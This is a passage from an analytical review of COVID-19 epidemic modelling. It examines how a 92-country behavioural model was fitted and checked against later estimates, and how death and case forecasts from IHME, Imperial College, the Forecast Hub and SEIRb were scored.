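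In the model, the risk of death from an infection depends on severity, hospital care and age. Age structure alone makes an infection almost nine times as likely to be fatal in Japan as in Kenya. The model also lowers the risk by an average of about a third each time cumulative infections double, to account for better treatment and greater caution among older people.

In the model, testing affects the epidemic itself because people learn about deaths partly from official figures. A country with few tests reports fewer deaths, so its people take fewer precautions, and infections grow even further beyond what its tests can detect.

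### From reports to parameters

The modellers took some values from earlier research, including the average durations, the 70% sensitivity of the tests and the way the risk of death rises with age. They supplied the daily number of tests as data. They estimated another 2,027 parameters from daily reports of cases and deaths and, for some countries, from excess deaths. Three of these parameters apply everywhere, and each country has 22 of its own, such as the normal transmission rate, the date of the first infection and the strength of fatigue.

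All of these parameters stay constant over time. A modeller who lets the transmission rate vary from week to week can match almost any past wave, but then has to guess how the rate will change next. With constant parameters, the waves have to come from the model's feedback loops, the weather and changes in testing. But constant parameters also make the model miss events such as Thanksgiving gatherings in the United States.

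To compare simulated and real reports, the modellers used the likelihood, which is the probability of the real data if a given set of parameters were true. For a day on which the model expects $\mu$ reports, they calculated it from a negative binomial distribution, with variance

$$\mu+\varepsilon\mu^2.$$

The simpler Poisson distribution has a variance of $\mu$. If the model predicts 100 deaths, the Poisson standard deviation is 10, so a day with 150 deaths is five standard deviations away and would strongly shift the parameter estimates to fit it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the standard deviation is 33 and the same day is 1.5 standard deviations away. The fitting procedure also estimates $\varepsilon$, so countries with erratic reports get a larger value.

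The modellers added up the logarithms of these probabilities over all days, which treats each day's error as independent. But errors can last for weeks, for example when a holiday season raises transmission. The larger variance makes up for some of this, but probably not all, so the estimates may look more certain than they are.

A country with one small wave provides too little information to estimate 22 parameters. The modellers therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian method, in which each country's estimates draw on data from the others. They assumed that a parameter's national values follow a normal distribution around a common average, and subtracted a penalty from the log-likelihood for departures from it:

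$$\sum_{i,k}\frac{(\theta_{ik}-\bar\theta_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is parameter $k$ in country $i$, $\bar\theta_k$ is its average across countries, and $\sigma_k$ is the variation the modellers allowed. For the share of infections without symptoms, the average is about 50% and $\sigma_k$ is 3 percentage points. A value of 56% in one country carries a penalty of 2 units of log-likelihood, so it is worth adopting only if it makes that country's data at least 7.4 times as likely.

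The modellers chose each $\sigma_k$ by judgement, with small values for biological traits and larger ones for behaviour. *Supplementary Materials for Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19* acknowledges that this is subjective but argues that the alternatives are worse, because a model with more freedom might fit the data for the wrong reasons. This defence is reasonable, but choosing the values this way limits what the results can show. The modellers reported that the share without symptoms varied little between countries, as one would expect of a biological trait, but they had largely built this into the method by giving it a small $\sigma_k$.

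The modellers also assumed that about 90% of excess deaths missing from the official COVID-19 count were due to the disease, and penalised estimates far from that figure. They tried to include obesity, chronic disease and liver disease, but dropped them because the estimates were unreliable. They smoothed irregular reports and filled gaps in the testing data, and warned that this might have produced unrealistically large early outbreaks in the Czech Republic, France, Greece and Slovakia.

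To see how much the choice of $\sigma_k$ mattered, the modellers repeated the work with all the values four times as large and then a quarter as large. Total infections up to December 2020 changed by about 3% and 2%, respectively, and deaths by about 1%. Projections for individual countries were far less stable. Ghana's projected infection rate rose almost tenfold with the larger values, and Iraq's rose almost fourteenfold with the smaller ones. The modellers therefore advised caution about the projections for 22 countries.

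Finding the best parameters is difficult because a search can stop at a local peak, where every small change worsens the fit even though a better one exists elsewhere. The modellers started with three to five countries that had large outbreaks and searched from many random points. A hundred searches might end at two to four peaks, with one clearly the best. The modellers then alternated between fitting each country and updating the shared values, before finally adjusting everything together.

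To measure uncertainty, the modelers used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible parameter values that mostly visits values that fit well. For each country, they discarded the first 600,000 or so steps and drew samples from the next 400,000. The middle 95% of the sampled values form a 95% credible interval. They kept the shared values fixed during these walks, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about those values. Even with this simplification, the full set of analyses took about two weeks on a 48-core server.

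### Estimates to December 2020

Up to 22 December 2020, estimated infections were 7.03 times the official count and estimated deaths were 1.44 times. That is nearly 500 million infections, about a tenth of the 4.92 billion people in the 92 countries, and 2.07 million deaths. The estimated infection fatality rate was 0.51% (95% interval 0.47% to 0.53%). Dividing the deaths by the infections gives a lower figure, presumably because many deaths from December's infections had not yet occurred.

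Official death counts were more complete than case counts because people who die are usually very ill first, which makes them more likely to get tested. Estimated infections ranged from 3.2 times the official count at the 10th percentile of countries to 18 times at the 90th. In the model, this ratio cannot fall below about 1.43 even if everyone gets tested, because the tests miss 30% of infections.

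National IFRs ranged from 0.04% in Qatar to 1.99% in France, and there are reasons to doubt both extremes. Qatar had large outbreaks among migrant workers, who are mostly young, but the model has no separate group for them. France was one of the countries with doubtful testing data, and the average error in its simulated cumulative deaths was 90% of the mean.

An earlier version of the model covered 84 countries up to 18 June 2020. Walsh's *COVID-19 cases are 12 times higher than reported* gives its estimates as 11.8 times the official count for infections and 1.48 times for deaths, with an infection fatality rate of 0.68%. Wider testing would have reduced the ratio for infections by December, although the modellers had also changed the model and added data.

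Both versions included a simulation in which every country had tested 0.1% of its population a day since March 2020. This reduced infections by 40% by mid-June in the earlier version, but by only 14% by December in the later one. Early testing seems to have only delayed many infections, which is plausible if people take fewer precautions when they hear of fewer deaths.

### Four checks on the estimates

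The modellers first checked how well the model reproduced the data used to fit it. Across the whole sample, the average error was 5.6% of the mean for cumulative infections and 5.0% for cumulative deaths. The error was below 20% in 69 countries for infections and in 64 for deaths. These figures are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear, because cumulative counts can only rise and two rising curves usually resemble each other. In the Maldives, the model explained 97% of the variation in cumulative deaths but less than 1% of the variation in daily deaths. Across all countries, the 95% intervals contained 80% of the daily infection reports and 85% of the daily death reports.

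The modellers also tested the fitting method on artificial data. They simulated the 92 countries with known parameters, added random errors that persisted for about ten days, and estimated the parameters again. Most estimates were close to the true values, with a median error of 21% of the width of the 95% interval. But the intervals were too narrow:

| Stated interval | True values inside it |
|---|---|
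| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 98% | 75% |

*Supplementary Materials for Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19* describes these results as close to the theoretical ones, which overstates the match. The true values of two parameters, the average severity of COVID-19 and the basic risk of death, fell outside the 95% interval in every country, although the estimates were very close to them. Without those two parameters, coverage would still have been only about 74%. The test also favoured the model, because the same equations had generated the data. It could show whether the method recovers the right parameters when those equations are correct, but it could not test the equations themselves.

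Antibody surveys provided more independent evidence because the modellers had not used them to fit the model. Of the nine countries for which the modellers found national estimates, the model's infection totals were close to the estimates for seven and higher than those for Spain and Luxembourg. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) later estimated the IFR by matching 2,073 surveys to deaths from COVID-19, including deaths missing from official counts.

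In the hardest check, the modellers fitted the model to data up to 30 September 2020 and compared its projections with the next 82 days of data. The 95% intervals contained 70% of the observations for infections and 72% for deaths. The model predicted second waves in Belarus, Russia and the United Kingdom before they were visible in the case data, and it projected the third waves in Iran, Israel and the United States well. Its autumn projections were too high for India and too low for Turkey. The average error in daily infections was 13% of the mean in Russia, 41% in the United States, 102% in India and 618% in Zambia.

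The modellers used the numbers of tests that countries actually carried out during the 82 days, so this was not quite a forecast. Nobody could have known those numbers on 30 September, and they carry some information about the epidemic if countries test more as outbreaks grow. The modellers also had no outside benchmark because, they explained, nobody else had tried to match a model to infections and deaths in so many countries. They could still have used a constant model for comparison.

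### When early data can reveal behaviour

Early deaths provide little information about responsiveness, $\alpha$, because the response is still small. In the SEIRb formula with $\gamma=1$, a perceived risk of 0.01 deaths per million per day cuts transmission by 1% if $\alpha$ is 1 and by 9% if it is 10. Random variation can easily hide that difference. At one death per million per day, the cuts are 50% and 91%, a difference that is easy to detect.

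Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, measured how long modellers have to wait for enough data to estimate a model's parameters. They used an SEIRb model with random disturbances to create 100 artificial epidemics. They then tried to recover the normal transmission rate, responsiveness and the delay in perceiving risk from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths.

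Sixty days of data were enough to estimate the transmission rate well. At that point, the estimates of responsiveness and delay were still biased and widely scattered, and they became reliable only after a full wave had passed. This result held for delays of 20 to 200 days, because a longer delay also makes the first wave longer.

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan also repeated the exercise once with added data on people's contacts and once with a plain SEIR model, which has no behavioural response. The table shows the error in projected deaths over the following year, compared with the error of SEIRb after 60 days.

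| Data available | SEIRb | SEIRb with contact data | Plain SEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Reference | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| 120 days | 36% lower | 79% lower | 93% higher |
| 365 days | 82% lower | 82% lower | 36% lower |

The plain model did slightly better at first because it had only one parameter to estimate and people had hardly begun to react, but it did badly two months later. Contact data were most valuable after 120 days, and even small samples helped. After a year, data on deaths alone were enough.

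These results are a best case because Osi and Ghaffarzadegan knew the correct equations, had exact death counts and estimated only three parameters. The 92-country model had 22 parameters per country and relied on flawed counts. Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman noted that, in their own model, a low initial reproduction number with a weak response could match the same early data as a high one with a strong response.

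### The scenarios for June 2021

After fitting the model to data up to 22 December 2020, the modellers projected infections and deaths to 30 June 2021 under four scenarios:

- **Baseline.** Testing and behavioural parameters stay the same and there is no vaccination. Cumulative infections reach 900 million, with about 4.05 million deaths.
- **Greater responsiveness.** Countries become 20% more responsive to risk, which reduces contacts by an average of 7%. Infections are 14% lower than in the baseline and deaths are 12% lower.
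- **Vaccination.** Every country gives the perfect vaccine described earlier at a constant rate that would cover everyone by the end of 2021. Infections are 2.7% lower, at 875 million, and deaths are 9.1% lower, at 3.68 million.
- **Both.** Infections are 16% lower.

The modellers warned that their scenarios were not predictions. The scenarios did not include new variants, although Alpha was already spreading and Delta followed. Later estimates can show whether the baseline was realistic, but they cannot test the claim that greater responsiveness would have saved more lives than vaccination, because nobody can observe 2021 under both conditions.

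Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2*, combined cases, hospital admissions, deaths and 2,817 data points from antibody surveys. They corrected the surveys for vaccination and for the tendency of tests to miss older infections. Their estimates of the share of the world's population ever infected are well above the model's:

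| | 92-country model | Barber and colleagues, whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 10% (22 December) | 13.7% (1 October) to 24.1% (15 February 2021) |
| Mid-2021 | 18% (baseline projection) | 35.0% (after India's Delta wave) |

The worldwide figures include China, which the modellers left out for lack of testing data and which belongs to the region with the lowest infection rate. Including it probably makes the gap look smaller than it was. Delta cannot explain the gap in 2020 either, so the projections started from too low a base.

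The model's death toll was probably too low as well. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 4.47 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020, and *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* gives 5.89 million. Both figures for 2020 are already higher than the 4.05 million deaths the model projected by the end of June 2021. Part of the difference arises because these estimates cover more countries and include deaths from disrupted health care. But the model's 92 countries included all the places with major outbreaks up to that time except Brazil and China. The model could account for deaths that officials missed for lack of tests, but it had little data for places where people died without any official record and nobody had counted excess deaths.

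The model's IFR estimate of 0.51% appears more accurate than its totals, which were too low. Barber and colleagues estimated a worldwide IFR of 0.4% (interval 0.3% to 0.5%) up to 14 November 2021. That period includes most of the first year of vaccination, and vaccination would have lowered the figure. The model's IFR could be about right despite the low totals because it is a ratio of deaths to infections, so errors in the same direction partly cancel out.

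Errors for individual countries were sometimes much larger than errors in the totals. The baseline projected 115 million infections in the United States by the end of June 2021. Barber and colleagues' regional figures imply about 113 million there by mid-November, so the projection was somewhat high. The baseline projected 60 million infections in India (95% interval 57 to 65 million). South Asia had an estimated 1.34 billion infections by mid-November 2021, and Msemburi and colleagues attribute 4.74 million excess deaths to India alone in 2020 and 2021, many of them in the Delta wave, which the model did not include.

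## Scoring forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

A projection from one model on one date, like the 92-country projection to June 2021, can turn out right or wrong by luck. To judge a forecasting method, evaluators need many forecasts for the same places and dates, all made before the outcome. No such collection existed in March 2020, when governments began to act on forecasts, so the first arguments about accuracy focused on a few well-known forecasts.

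### The first forecasts

In late March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) forecast 81,114 COVID-19 deaths in the United States over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106. It expected fewer than 10 deaths a day by about the start of June. By late July the country had reported about 150,000 deaths, almost twice the central forecast but just inside the interval. IHME's forecast of when deaths would subside was much less accurate, since hundreds of Americans were still dying every day in June and the deadliest winter followed.

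The early end followed from the method. IHME fitted this curve to cumulative deaths per head:

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\Big[1+\operatorname{erf}\big(k(t-m)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the final death toll per head, $m$ is the day on which daily deaths peak, $k$ sets how steeply they rise, and erf is the error function, which produces an S-shaped curve. Daily deaths are the slope of $D$:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{pk}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-k^2(t-m)^2}.$$

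The curve is a symmetrical bell, so if deaths take three weeks to climb from a tenth of their peak to the peak, they take three weeks to fall back to a tenth and then drop almost to zero. It cannot produce a plateau or a second wave. Wuhan, the one place in the data where deaths had levelled off, strongly influenced the long-range forecast. IHME also assumed that every state would adopt strict distancing within a week and keep it in place.

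According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME's team avoided the SEIR model, objecting that models with random mixing ignored changes in behaviour and therefore predicted millions of American deaths. The team also trusted death counts more than case counts while tests were scarce. But KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quoted researchers in London who said IHME's projections rested on a "statistical model with no epidemiologic basis".

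Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) found that actual deaths fell outside the 95% intervals of IHME's next-day forecasts far more often than the expected 5% of the time. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the model as a conditional projection that critics mistook for a forecast. That may excuse the error about June, but not the misses one day ahead, because a change in distancing takes weeks to affect deaths. IHME stopped relying on the curve alone at the end of April and added an SEIR model.

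The other famous early projection, Imperial College London's Report 9 of 16 March 2020, put deaths at 510,000 in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. The totals were so large because, with behaviour fixed, only immunity could stop the epidemic. Its authors thought this scenario unlikely, so the much lower death tolls of that spring do not show that the projection was wrong. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* makes the same defence of such early models in general, but concedes that modellers could have stated outright that their worst case would never occur in practice. A frightening projection can also change behaviour and so help prevent the outcome it describes.

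### The claim that forecasting had failed

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that exaggerated forecasts had pushed governments into harmful lockdowns. New York's governor had expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but hospitals in the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients on 10 April, when the number in intensive care first declined. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. Even short-term forecasts disagreed widely. In early June 2020, eight models predicted between 2,419 and 11,190 American deaths in a single week about three weeks later.

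Ioannidis and his co-authors blamed inaccurate forecasts on poor early data, models that assumed everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and small errors that grow in exponential calculations. They also suspected that modellers adjusted their assumptions to fit the prevailing mood, and that extreme forecasts were more likely to reach the public.

Some of their comparisons are weak. For Tennessee, they compared a forecast of 15,500 hospital beds with a figure of 1,232, but the second number was a revised forecast, not a count of patients. For California, they compared a projection that at least 1.2 million adults would need hospital care with the share of beds in use in mid-April. The figure of 140,000 for New York was an upper limit, and the state had closed most businesses before the peak. The Georgia example is much stronger because the reopening that the model assumed did take place.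 An error of that size could occur if people stayed cautious after the reopening and the model did not include a behavioural response.

*(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argued that IHME's flaws were not typical of more serious models. It also noted that on 9 April Ioannidis had himself estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. The United States passed 100,000 deaths before the end of May. His estimate and IHME's central forecast were both too low, while several forecasts of hospital demand were too high, so the early forecasts do not show a consistent bias towards pessimism.

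Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, rejected single-number forecasts. In his view, "the forecasters would have been wrong even if they got the prediction right." The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but had received unreliable ones, whereas Taleb thought a single number was the wrong basis for a decision. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo had studied 72 historical epidemics and found a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for most of the deaths, so an average is a poor guide to the danger.

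Ioannidis and colleagues replied that historians record the worst epidemics and forget countless small ones, which makes extremes look too common. This is a fair objection to using the 72 cases to estimate how often large epidemics occur. It is weaker once a virus has reached more than 100 countries, because the outbreak is by then clearly not a small one. The blog post supported Taleb's main statistical point, that a forecast should give a distribution of outcomes, but added that good distributions are very hard to produce.

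### Whether anyone can forecast a turning point

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, made a more basic argument. They held that nobody can calculate the peak or the end of an epidemic precisely in advance, even with perfect data. Their model divides people into susceptible, infectious and removed, and adds a stock of susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at rate $q$ and leave it at rate $p$, so in the long run a share $p/(p+q)$ remains in circulation. While only a small part of the population has caught the virus, the reproduction number moves from $R_0$ towards

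$$R_\infty = R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Suppose $R_0$ is 3. If 30% of susceptible people stay in circulation, $R_\infty$ is 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If 40% do, it is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. In both cases the rise in infections slows during the first weeks of a lockdown, so forecasters cannot tell from the slowdown alone whether the outbreak will shrink or keep growing. The difference becomes large later. If infections last ten days on average, the number of infectious people after 60 days falls by 45% at 0.9 but increases to 3.3 times its starting level at 1.2.

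Castro and his co-authors fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. The model matched those data well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This does not refute the forecast, since events with a 26% chance happen often, and Spain closed its remaining non-essential businesses on 30 March, just after the data ended.

They then added data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak. The estimated date on which active cases would drop below 1,000 still ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October. By then Spain was in a second wave, so even this range was far too narrow. The model kept the rates of entering and leaving confinement constant after the lockdown began, so it could not represent people relaxing once the danger seemed to have passed.

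Even with error-free artificial data, a fit to the growth phase allowed a wide range of futures, and adding more data did not always narrow it. Castro and colleagues concluded that modellers should give probabilities of different outcomes. Their argument against precise dates is convincing, but they overstate how quickly forecasts diverge when rising deaths make people more careful. In that case, as in SEIRb, $R$ returns towards 1, so a small initial error in $R$ does not keep compounding for months.

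Models could sometimes forecast the approximate date of a peak in deaths. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* tested four models on the peaks of spring and summer 2020. The best was YYG, by the independent data scientist Youyang Gu. Its forecasts made three to six weeks before a peak were wrong about the date by roughly 15 days or less. The four models' forecasts of the peak's size were generally wrong by about 50%. A hospital could use such a forecast to prepare for a difficult month, but not to schedule staff for a particular week.

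### What the Forecast Hub changed

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020. Teams submitted forecasts every week in a common format, and the Hub kept them in a public archive, so a team could not choose afterwards which of its predictions counted. Teams also knew in advance that evaluators would compare their death forecasts with the counts published by Johns Hopkins University. By 3 May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the archive held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models.

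The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams made explicit or implicit assumptions about them. The Hub also ran two models of its own. One of these, the baseline, was a constant model with prediction intervals whose width depended on past week-to-week changes in deaths.

The Hub at first made its ensemble by averaging the models' values at each probability level. From late July 2020 it took the median instead, on which one badly wrong model has little effect. Suppose five models predict 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,200 and 6,000 deaths. Their average is 2,030, higher than four of the five forecasts, while the median is 1,050.

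In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models that had submitted forecasts regularly between late April 2020 and late October 2021. Some teams had skipped difficult weeks or states, so the evaluators adjusted each score for how difficult the team's forecasts were. The baseline scores 1, so a score of 0.61 means 39% less error than the baseline. The table shows six of the models, for forecasts one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states.

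| Model | Relative weighted interval score | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | Outcomes inside 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The ensemble had the best score and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. A median usually has forecasts on either side of it, and one of them will often be closer to the outcome. The model with the closest forecast kept changing, so the ensemble was the safest choice for a health department that had to choose a forecast in advance.

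Evaluators need to check a model's intervals as well as its errors. IHME's newer model scored clearly better than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes. Most models' 95% intervals also contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, though the shortfall was rarely this large.

Using more types of data did not guarantee better forecasts. Four of the seven best-scoring individual models used data beyond cases, hospital admissions and deaths, such as mobility or demographics, and three did not. The best performers included both models of transmission and models that mainly extended past patterns.

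The ensemble was least reliable when officials most needed a warning. Models generally predicted too few deaths as waves grew and too many as they receded. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but they were very wide. Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models only by such periods. A model that predicts a sharp turn every week will score well if evaluators select only the weeks in which one occurred.

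### How error grows with the horizon

Across the teams that Cramer and her co-authors compared, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead. The baseline's average score worsened even more, from 35.8 to 70.1, so the number of models with a better average score than the baseline rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four.

Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times their errors at one week. The largest part of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models did not allow enough for another rise in deaths. This is a serious weakness when forecasting the end of a pandemic, because a new wave would postpone it.

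*Enhancing long-term forecasting*, the 2022 study by Rahmandad and colleagues that introduced SEIRb, examined horizons of up to 20 weeks in more detail. It used 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made by 61 models on the Hub for 57 locations, with forecast dates from 13 April 2020 to 29 March 2021. The error grew by an average of 8% with each additional week, which compounds to a factor of 4.3 over 19 weeks. This is close to the upper end of what Cramer and her co-authors found.

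The 8% average combines a fast early increase in error with a slower later one. The regressions in *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, a supplement to the study, imply that the constant model's typical error roughly doubled between one and four weeks ahead, then grew by about 75% between four and 14 weeks. These figures are approximate because the samples differ somewhat between horizons, but Cramer and her co-authors also found no clear difference in accuracy between 8 and 20 weeks. An epidemic's course seems to lose most of its predictability within the first month or two of the forecast.

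### Which kinds of model did better

Two of the researchers classified each model by its method to find out why some were more accurate. About half of the modelling groups used SEIR-type models. Another 38% used non-mechanistic models, which fit a curve, a regression or a machine-learning system to past data without representing transmission. About 12% combined several models into their own ensemble.

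The researchers then compared each type with the constant model for the same place, forecast date and horizon. They measured the absolute error in deaths per head and took its logarithm, so that a few enormous misses would not decide the result. They left out the Hub's own ensemble and the agent-based models. Converted into percentages, some of the differences were:

| Weeks ahead | SEIR-type with state resetting | SEIR-type without resetting | Non-mechanistic | Teams' own ensembles |
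|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% more error | 25% more | 15% more | 13% more |
| 4 | 16% less | about equal | about equal | 4% less |
| 6 | 17% less | 6% less | 3% less | 8% more |
| 8 | 22% less | 2% less | 3% more | none |
| 12 | 12% less | 1% less | 9% more | none |
| 14 | 14% less | 8% more | 16% more | none |

At one week, the constant model beat every type of model on average, although some individual models beat it. Non-mechanistic models and ensembles were more accurate than ordinary SEIR-type models at first, but less accurate after four to five weeks, as one would expect. A flexible curve can follow last month's deaths closely, but it doesn't represent the supply of susceptible people or the process of infection, so little keeps it realistic months ahead.

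However, the reversal was small. At six weeks, SEIR-type models without state resetting were only about three percentage points better than non-mechanistic ones, relative to the constant model. The gap between SEIR-type models with state resetting and all the other models was much larger.

State resetting adjusts a model's current stocks to the latest data before it projects forward. A simulation that starts in February and runs to October accumulates errors along the way, and by October it may have too many infectious people even if its parameters are good. Modellers can estimate the right number from deaths. With $x$ recent deaths per day and an average infectious period of $\tau$ days, a simple version is

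$$I^* = \frac{x}{\text{IFR}}\,\tau\,(1+s),$$

where $s$ corrects for the recent trend, because deaths reflect infections from several weeks earlier. Take 10 deaths a day, an IFR of 0.5%, ten days of infectiousness and no trend. The deaths imply 2,000 infections a day and 20,000 infectious people. If the simulation has drifted to 30,000, the modeller resets it to 20,000 and avoids starting the projection 50% too high.

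Only 9% of the models on the Hub used state resetting. Rahmandad and his co-authors acknowledge that the advantage of these models may partly reflect the skill of the teams that thought of using it. After accounting for place and date, the researchers found that the type of model explained no more than about 2% of the variation in errors. In one check, models with detailed documentation did worse than undocumented ones at horizons of up to eight weeks, at least among teams outside universities. Writing documentation is unlikely to make a forecast worse, and the other associations deserve similar caution. The researchers treated them as hypotheses to test.

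### Why assuming no change works so well

The constant model is hard to beat because, as the SEIRb equations imply, people's responses tend to bring $R$ back towards 1. Most SEIR-type models on the Hub kept $R$ at its latest estimated value in their projections, which can produce much worse forecasts than assuming no change in the death rate.

Suppose $R$ is 1.3 on the forecast date and each round of transmission takes six days. People become more careful, and after two weeks $R$ drops to 1 and stays there. New infections rise by 84% in those two weeks and then level off. Eight weeks after the forecast date, a forecast that new infections would stay constant is 46% too low. A model that holds $R$ at 1.3 predicts almost twelve times the original number of new infections, which is more than six times the actual number.

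The constant model can never predict a wave or an end to the pandemic, but it is a useful benchmark because a complicated model that cannot beat it adds nothing, at least to the central forecast. The best models on the Hub beat it at every horizon up to 20 weeks, but their lead stopped growing after about 12 weeks. Long-range forecasts therefore contained some information, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Castro's argument, but the amount seemed to be limited.

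### Testing SEIRb with parts removed

Rahmandad and his co-authors built SEIRb to test which features improve a forecast. It included the behavioural response, state resetting and a seasonal effect of weather. They left out age, hospital care and travel, and fitted the model to each place separately. All the fitting took about four hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

They ran the model as if they had been forecasting at the time. On each of 46 weekly dates from May 2020 to March 2021, they fitted it to the data up to that point and projected deaths for the next 20 weeks in 53 states and territories. This gave 46,116 comparisons with reported deaths up to 17 May 2021. They then repeated the exercise with one feature missing each time:

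- Without the behavioural response, the forecasts were clearly worse than a median ensemble of the Hub's models and the SEIRb versions, and worse than most individual models.
- Without state resetting, they were worse at short horizons, but the difference disappeared beyond eight weeks.
- Without the weather effect, they lost some accuracy, especially at longer horizons.

This is better evidence than the comparison of 61 models because only one feature changes at a time. It shows that the response mattered greatly in this model, but varying transmission another way, such as with mobility data, might have given much of the same benefit.

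The complete SEIRb model outperformed the median ensemble. Among individual models with at least 50 forecasts at a given horizon, it ranked in the top ten for the first weeks and second beyond five weeks. The other leading models at long horizons were IHME and YYG, both SEIR-type models with state resetting. IHME's high rank is surprising given its first forecasts, but by then its modellers had replaced the bell curve with a model in which restrictions returned when projected deaths crossed a threshold, so it also included a feedback from deaths to behaviour.

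The long-range ranking compares fewer models than the short-range one. About half of the models did not forecast beyond four weeks, and only a handful of teams regularly forecast more than 12 weeks ahead. An ensemble also loses some of its advantage when it has few forecasts to combine.

There is only weak evidence that SEIRb was especially good at forecasts that spanned a peak or a trough, as it should have been if behavioural feedback produces waves. *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting* separates forecasts with a turning point between the forecast date and the target date from those without one. Every type of model did worse when there was a turning point. SEIRb and IHME stayed near the top at longer horizons in both groups, but they did not gain a distinct advantage when deaths changed direction.

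### How far the SEIRb result can be trusted

SEIRb's designers built it after the events, so it never competed in real time. They already knew that the United States had gone through several waves and that models without a behavioural response had performed poorly. They withheld later data when fitting each forecast, but they chose the equations with this knowledge. In one small example, they used estimates of the weather effect that had been public since May 2020, but strengthened them with an adjustment from their later 92-country work. Teams on the Hub also had to rely on death counts that states sometimes revised afterwards, a problem that a retrospective study can largely avoid.

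The 46,116 comparisons are also far from independent, because deaths rose in most states in the autumn of 2020 and fell in most of them early in 2021, and the 20-week forecasts from neighbouring dates overlap. A model that happened to predict the timing of the winter peak well would score well in thousands of comparisons. Rahmandad and his co-authors raise this problem and warn against rankings based on a few dozen data points or a single place. But even thousands of points from one country over a year cover only a few national waves.

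The main analysis scores only central forecasts, so it does not test SEIRb's estimates of uncertainty. In an additional analysis of 95% intervals from the Hub's models, SEIR-type models with state resetting had a larger advantage than in the main analysis, but SEIRb was not included.

For questions about how the pandemic would end, the main limitation is that the last forecasts date from March 2021, before Delta and Omicron. The researchers stopped there partly because vaccination and new variants had changed the course of the pandemic. SEIRb does not include waning immunity, so it could not have represented the Omicron wave.

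### Later waves and the case forecasts

Evaluations of case forecasts extend further into the period of new variants. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to December 2021. Ensembles again did better than other approaches. But the 95% intervals were too narrow while cases were growing in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave, when they contained fewer than half of the outcomes.

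Cases are harder to forecast than deaths because reported cases rise several weeks before deaths do, while no equally good early signal exists for cases. The share of infections that tests detect can also change quickly, so a model may predict infections well and still miss the official case count.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024) is more critical. About two thirds of the models that forecast cases failed to beat a forecast of no change, and a third failed to beat a straight-line trend. Errors grew during the pandemic, and no type of model, including ensembles, was best in every wave.

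Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement about ensembles. The 2024 study used the mean absolute percentage error, which ignores prediction intervals and limits the error to 100% for forecasts that are too low but not for those that are too high. The larger study of case forecasts used the weighted interval score and adjusted for missing forecasts, so its comparison of ensembles with other models is more reliable. The finding about the no-change forecast is better supported, because the constant model also performed well for deaths.

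The 2024 study also questions whether the CDC should have put such forecasts on its website, where they looked official and could influence policy. This concern is reasonable for individual models, but removing the ensemble as well would have left officials with the single models it usually outperformed, or with their own guesses. The CDC would have done better to show each forecast beside the no-change baseline and report how often its intervals had contained the outcome in earlier waves.

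## Scoring projections that rest on scenarios

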